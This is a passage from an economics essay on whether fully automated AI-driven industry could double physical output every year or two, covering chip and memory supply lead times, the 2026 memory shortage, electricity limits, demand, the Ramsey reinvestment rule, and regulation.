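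If factories ran around the clock and new equipment worked as soon as it was built, electricity generation would double in 2.4 years. With plausible delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling would take about four years and the next about two. Even if the economy saved only 30% of its output and new capital took a year to become useful, the first doubling would take less than seven years.

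Saving more than about 70% would hardly help, because machine makers couldn't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most. Most are homes, shops and hospitals, which people are using and would make poor factories.

During the boom, investors would compete for machinery and construction crews, so Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. More people might also work in factories while the boom lasted.

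Four years is probably optimistic, because it assumes a planner who knows exactly what the economy will need and has capable robots for every job from the first day. Real investors would have to guess what will be needed, and the first automated factories would probably have problems at first, as factories did when they adopted earlier AI. However, companies might already have built many robots and machine tools before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

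### Can spending overcome long lead times for chips?

An industry average can hide one product that everything else depends on. Some of Binder's critics think advanced chips could be that product. A chip plant takes five years to go from concept to volume production, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The critics doubt that even enormous spending could double such a complicated industry every year.

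Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build plants far ahead of demand. The arithmetic supports this once growth is under way. If the economy doubles every year, a plant that takes five years to build will open in an economy 32 times as large, so chipmakers have to start 32 times as much capacity as they currently need. If the materials sit in the unfinished plant for two and a half years on average, the delay multiplies their effective cost by 5.7 (2^2.5). Data centres, including their chips, make up about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so this increase would raise their share to only about 3%.

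Extra spending couldn't make the first new chip plants open much sooner. For about five years after the boom began, most advanced chips would have to come from plants that already existed or were under construction. On Binder's central assumption that eight chips can replace 130 workers, replacing all 160 million American workers would take about 10 million chips. Chipmakers could supply that many, since they already produce millions of AI chips a year. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power, which is within the plausible range, the country would need about a billion chips, and a shortage could last for years.

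The dispute therefore depends more on how much computing it takes to replace a worker than on how fast companies can build plants. Binder expects the amount of computing needed to fall quickly but has not studied chip supply in detail. Another reader suggested that older chips, which are easier to make in large numbers, might be good enough for many purposes.

### The memory shortage

The 2026 memory chip shortage shows what happens when demand grows faster than factories can expand. Data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output this year, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Four large technology companies tripled their annual spending on AI data centres in two years, from $217 billion to about $650 billion. Memory prices have already made phones more expensive, and Popal and colleagues expect them to keep rising until at least 2028.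 AI and cloud companies have been signing three- to five-year contracts, and memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to such deals (Han 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

Memory supply is slow to respond to demand, partly for physical reasons. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start production. AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking several memory chips. Producing the same amount of memory this way takes far more silicon wafers, as TechInsights analysts explain in 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*. A factory that switches to high-bandwidth memory therefore produces less memory in total.

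Manufacturers have also chosen to be cautious. IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers put profit ahead of volume. An analyst interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* says chipmakers don't want to own plants they can't use in seven or eight years. Their caution is reasonable, because gluts have often followed memory shortages. By July 2026, investors were already worrying about the next glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

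Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three largest memory chip producers, expect the chip shortage to last for years despite investing more (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). They plan to spend 800 trillion won on four new plants in south-western South Korea. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects 2028 to be the turning point, when a wave of new plants increases production.

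A shortage like this is poor evidence for a long-run limit on physical output. The world has not run out of silicon, and companies are building more plants because prices are high. The shortage shows how slowly supply can adjust, which matters much more in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubled every year, an industry that took three years to expand and hadn't planned for the growth would end up with an eighth of the capacity it needed.

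AI companies also coped with the memory shortage by outbidding phone makers, who then made fewer phones. An industry can grow this way while it is small compared with the rest of the economy, but a whole economy can't. If every industry needed twice as much memory each year, outbidding one another would only raise prices.

Electricity supply shows similar delays. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to roughly double their electricity use by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about 15% growth a year, which is very fast for an electricity user but far slower than doubling every year. Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment are limiting this growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grid can support. Robots could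 build power lines and transformers faster, but they couldn't resolve disputes faster over where the lines should go.

### Would people want so much?

One reader of Binder's analysis asked who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If that number doubled every year for ten years, factories would make 92 billion a year, or about 11 for every person on Earth.

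Economists call the underlying idea diminishing marginal utility, which means that the more people consume, the less they value additional consumption. They often use a number, η, to measure how quickly that value falls. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, so $1,000 is worth ten times as much to someone who lives on $10,000 a year as to someone who lives on $100,000. If η is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and the same $1,000 is worth a hundred times as much to the poorer person.

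As incomes rise, people spend a smaller share on goods. Americans spent around 60% of their consumer budgets on goods in 1950 and spend about a third now. But the amount of goods they buy has kept growing, and the average American now buys several times as much as in 1950. The share fell partly because goods became cheaper compared with services such as healthcare.

Most people outside the United States have far less than Americans do. Binder estimates that output would have to grow more than tenfold for everyone to live like a wealthy American, which would take about seven years even if output doubled every two years. Cheap production would also create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions and personal care at any hour.

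However, people's needs add to demand only if they can pay, and automation could take away the wages that most people live on. The owners of the robots might then build what they want while other people's needs remained unmet. Whether a billion poor households became customers would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed and shared the income.

Output could also keep growing without more consumers, as long as factory owners kept buying most of it to expand. But owners normally expand because they expect someone to want the final product, so investment can't replace other demand forever unless they have some other goal.

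Military competition could lead a government that fears its neighbour to keep reinvesting long after its citizens have all the goods they want. A country with twice as many drones as its rival may still want more, because the rival is building them too. Two equal economies might each be able to grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

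So lack of demand is unlikely to stop the first few doublings of physical output, but it could stop later ones. A thousandfold increase would require either products we can't yet imagine or owners who wanted growth for power, prestige or some other purpose.

### How much would people reinvest?

People might also slow growth simply by enjoying more of the output. Economists describe the choice with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

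*g* = (*G* − *δ*)/*η*

*G* is the growth rate if the economy reinvests everything, *g* is the growth rate that serves people best, and the discount rate, *δ*, is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. Something invested now grows at the rate *G*. But people will be richer later, so the value they put on extra consumption falls at the rate *ηg*, and they discount it by a further *δ* because it comes later. The rule sets the gain from investing equal to this total fall in value, so *G* = *δ* + *ηg*.

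With *G* = 0.788, *δ* = 0.02 and *η* = 2, the best growth rate is (0.788 − 0.02)/2, or 0.384. Output then doubles in about 1.8 years instead of 0.9, and people reinvest about half of what the economy could put into growth (0.384/0.788). The table shows how the answer changes with *η* when *δ* stays at 0.02.

| *η* | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Share reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.9 years | 97% |
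| 1.35 | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 72% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 49% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 7.2 years | 12% |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer for *η* was 1 and the average was 1.35. But those economists were thinking about ordinary growth. If people a hundred times richer than today had little use for anything more, *η* might be much higher for them. In the last row, where *η* is far above the usual estimates, output would still grow by about 10% a year, far faster than in any rich country now.

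A high risk of catastrophe would also reduce investment, because people might not live to enjoy the results. If *δ* were 0.20 instead of 0.02 and *η* stayed at 2, the growth rate would fall from 0.38 to 0.29, and doubling would take 2.4 years.

The rule works best for an economy already growing steadily. At the start, reinvesting 97% would leave households with almost nothing, and no elected government would survive that. But competition encourages reinvestment, since companies and countries that consume less soon outgrow those that consume more. The growth rate of 0.32 given at the start of this section accounts for slower reinvestment, costlier resources and construction delays. It is a reasonable central estimate if full automation happens, but no one has observed how people save when investments can double in a year.

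### Choosing not to build

Societies may decide they don't want an industrial explosion near them, or at all. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which uses a count by CNBC. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. An economy that doubled every two years would bring factories, mines and power lines near many more people.

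Different rules would slow growth by very different amounts. If every factory needed a permit that took two years, the boom would start later, but companies could apply early and buy materials only after approval, so growth might then be almost as fast as without the rule. A limit on quantity would slow growth much more. If a government let electricity supply grow by only 10% a year, and each unit of output needed as much electricity as before, the economy would take about seven years to double however many robots it had. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder describes roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, which is plausible if the rules cause delays but not if they limit quantities in this way.

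Binder expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned robot factories, companies could move to another. If the United States refused, China might go ahead and soon have a much larger industry. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the output, so countries that held back would face growing pressure to follow.

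The argument is strong for a single town or state, but weaker for a group of powerful countries acting together. Three companies make more than 90% of the world's working memory chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments that controlled those suppliers could make it very hard for anyone else to build a robot economy quickly. But they would have to trust each other and keep the agreement going while other countries tried to develop their own chips. Binder thinks some country would eventually go ahead, but a delay of ten or twenty years would still give people time to decide how to share the output and who should control the factories.
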